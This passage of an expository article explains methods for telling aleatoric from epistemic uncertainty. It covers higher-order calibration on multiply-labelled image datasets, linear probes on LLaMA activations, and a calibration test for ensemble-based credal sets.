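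A higher-order calibrated model's estimate of aleatoric uncertainty provably equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the cases with the same prediction. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty equals the spread of true probabilities among those cases. The proof makes no assumptions about how the data are generated. Two labels per case are enough when uncertainty is measured with the Brier score, but entropy requires more.

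An existing classifier doesn't need retraining. Researchers group cases by the classifier's prediction, collect k labels for each case in a calibration set, and record the tallies. If four out of five people label a picture "truck", that picture contributes a probability of 0.8 for "truck" to the group's mixture. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of face images each labelled with an emotion by ten people. The table shows the average error in the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, measured as entropy.

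| Labels per picture | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.615 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.349 |
| 4 | not reported | 0.139 |
| 5 | 0.158 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.041 |
| 50 | 0.026 | not reported |

With one label per picture, the method can't observe disagreement between people, so it attributes nothing to chance. A second label removes about 40% of the error. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308 on CIFAR-10H, about the same as the method with two labels. The smallest errors are slightly too low, because the "true" probabilities are shares of only about 50 labels per picture in one dataset and 10 in the other.

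The pictures whose uncertainty came out as mostly epistemic showed objects from odd angles or very close up, and people could label them easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty were generally blurred or ambiguous. A person looking at the pictures would sort them the same way.

### The price of the second number

Most datasets have one label per input, and for outcomes such as five-year survival a second label is impossible. Hospitals can ask a second doctor, but then the model learns to predict doctors' opinions. If every doctor misreads a certain kind of scan in the same way, their labels agree, and a model that predicts them has no ignorance left by this measure, even though it is wrong about the bone. A large model can supply any number of answers for training a smaller one, but the smaller model then learns to predict the large model's answers, including any consistent mistakes.

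Learning from long sets of labels also takes a lot of data, because the number of cases needed for each group grows with the number of possible tallies. Five yes-or-no labels have only six possible tallies, while five labels from ten classes have 2,002.

The guarantee is again an average over all cases with the same prediction. A patient with a credence of 0.6 and a V of 0.16 learns that credences like hers are typically off by 0.4. This is more than ordinary calibration would tell her, but she still doesn't learn whether her own credence is too high or too low. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues regard this limit as unavoidable because the model can't tell these cases apart.

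The guarantee also doesn't automatically carry over to new data. If the 0.6 group at a second hospital contained only truly ambiguous scans, the model would still output a V of 0.16, when the correct value is 0. Both teams tested their image models on pictures from the same source as the calibration pictures. The absurd ratios for malformed statements about π suggest that predictions of pairs can fail badly on unfamiliar inputs, just as ordinary confidence can.

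### Looking inside a language model

For language models, another way to get a second number is to use a larger model, which can stand in for the truth. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) contrast "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one right continuation, with "Vänern is", which has many. A model that is unsure how to continue must be ignorant in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

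They took words in new Wikipedia articles on which the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was unsure, with an entropy in a fixed narrow range, and ran a larger LLaMA on the same text. They counted the smaller model's uncertainty as ignorance where the larger model was nearly certain, and as chance where the larger model was about as unsure. They then trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the two kinds apart from the smaller model's activations alone.

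| Method | AUROC, larger model has 30 billion parameters | AUROC, larger model has 65 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's own entropy | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of 14 fine-tuned final layers | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe, Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Same probe, computer code | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Same probe, European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Same probe, question-and-answer sites | 0.88 | 0.88 |

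The entropy's score is low partly because the examples were all chosen from a narrow band of entropy. The ensemble is a weak baseline because its members share everything but their last layer, and shared training reduces disagreement. But the probe's score is high in absolute terms, and the probe remained useful on kinds of text it had never trained on. The small model's activations contain information about the source of its uncertainty that its probabilities don't show.

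A probe could succeed by recognising that a date or a name comes next, and that would still be a legitimate way to detect ignorance. Similarly, a person who can't say what "kichwa" means recognises her ignorance because she knows that words have definite meanings.

The test was easier than real use because it had equal numbers of both kinds of word and left out the cases in between. When Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues put those cases back, accuracy for the 65-billion-parameter comparison fell from the high 80s to about 75%. The method also misses ignorance that both models share, as does Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' comparison with a stronger model.

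They also tried to get the information without a probe. They had the small model propose a next word, showed it the text with that word filled in, and then asked it to continue the original text again. A model that adopts the suggestion presumably lacked the knowledge to predict the word. With LLaMA 7B, this method gave an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy. For the pair of 30- and 65-billion-parameter models, it fell to 0.61, perhaps because the larger model has little knowledge that the smaller one lacks. With the Pythia models, the method did no better than entropy.

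### Credences as sets

Some philosophers and statisticians would replace the single probability with a set of probabilities, called a credal set or an imprecise credence. A fair coin gets the single value 0.5, while the Swahili word might get every value from 0 to 1. A wider set expresses more ignorance. But the set doesn't always settle what to do. If the doctor's set runs from 0.1 to 0.5, applying the cast is best at one end of the range and leaving it off is best at the other.

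An ensemble provides a set of predictions made up of all weighted averages of its members' predictions. The set is valid if it contains the true probabilities for every input. One label per input is not enough to check this, so *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) tests the weaker condition that the set contains at least one calibrated model. The weights may vary between inputs because different members may be better on different inputs.

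They first train a small network to choose the weights that give the best-calibrated and most accurate average. They measure that average's calibration error on fresh data. They then replace the real labels with labels drawn from the average's probabilities, 100 times over, to see how much error chance alone would produce. The set fails the test if the real error is larger than 95% of the simulated errors.

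In the tests on real data, whether a set of predictions passed could depend entirely on how calibration error was measured. The tests used deep ensembles and dropout networks, in two designs, and two measures of error. On CIFAR-10, two of the six sets failed under each measure, both from dropout networks. On CIFAR-100, all six failed when the error was a squared difference, but only two failed when it was based on log loss. A deep ensemble of ResNet-18 networks passed the CIFAR-100 test based on log loss with a p-value of 1.00 and failed the one based on squared difference with a p-value of 0.00.

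If no weighted average is calibrated, the set must exclude the true probabilities for some inputs. Failing the test is evidence of this, though the test allows 5% false alarms and the weights may be chosen wrongly. Passing shows much less, as Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge, because many calibrated models are far from the truth. One dropout network passed on CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 51%. The earlier A-model and B-model would pass together, since each is calibrated, but for a patient with both markers their set contains only 0.7, while the true probability is 0.9. A set that always ran from 0 to 1 would also pass and be valid, but it would express complete ignorance about every patient.
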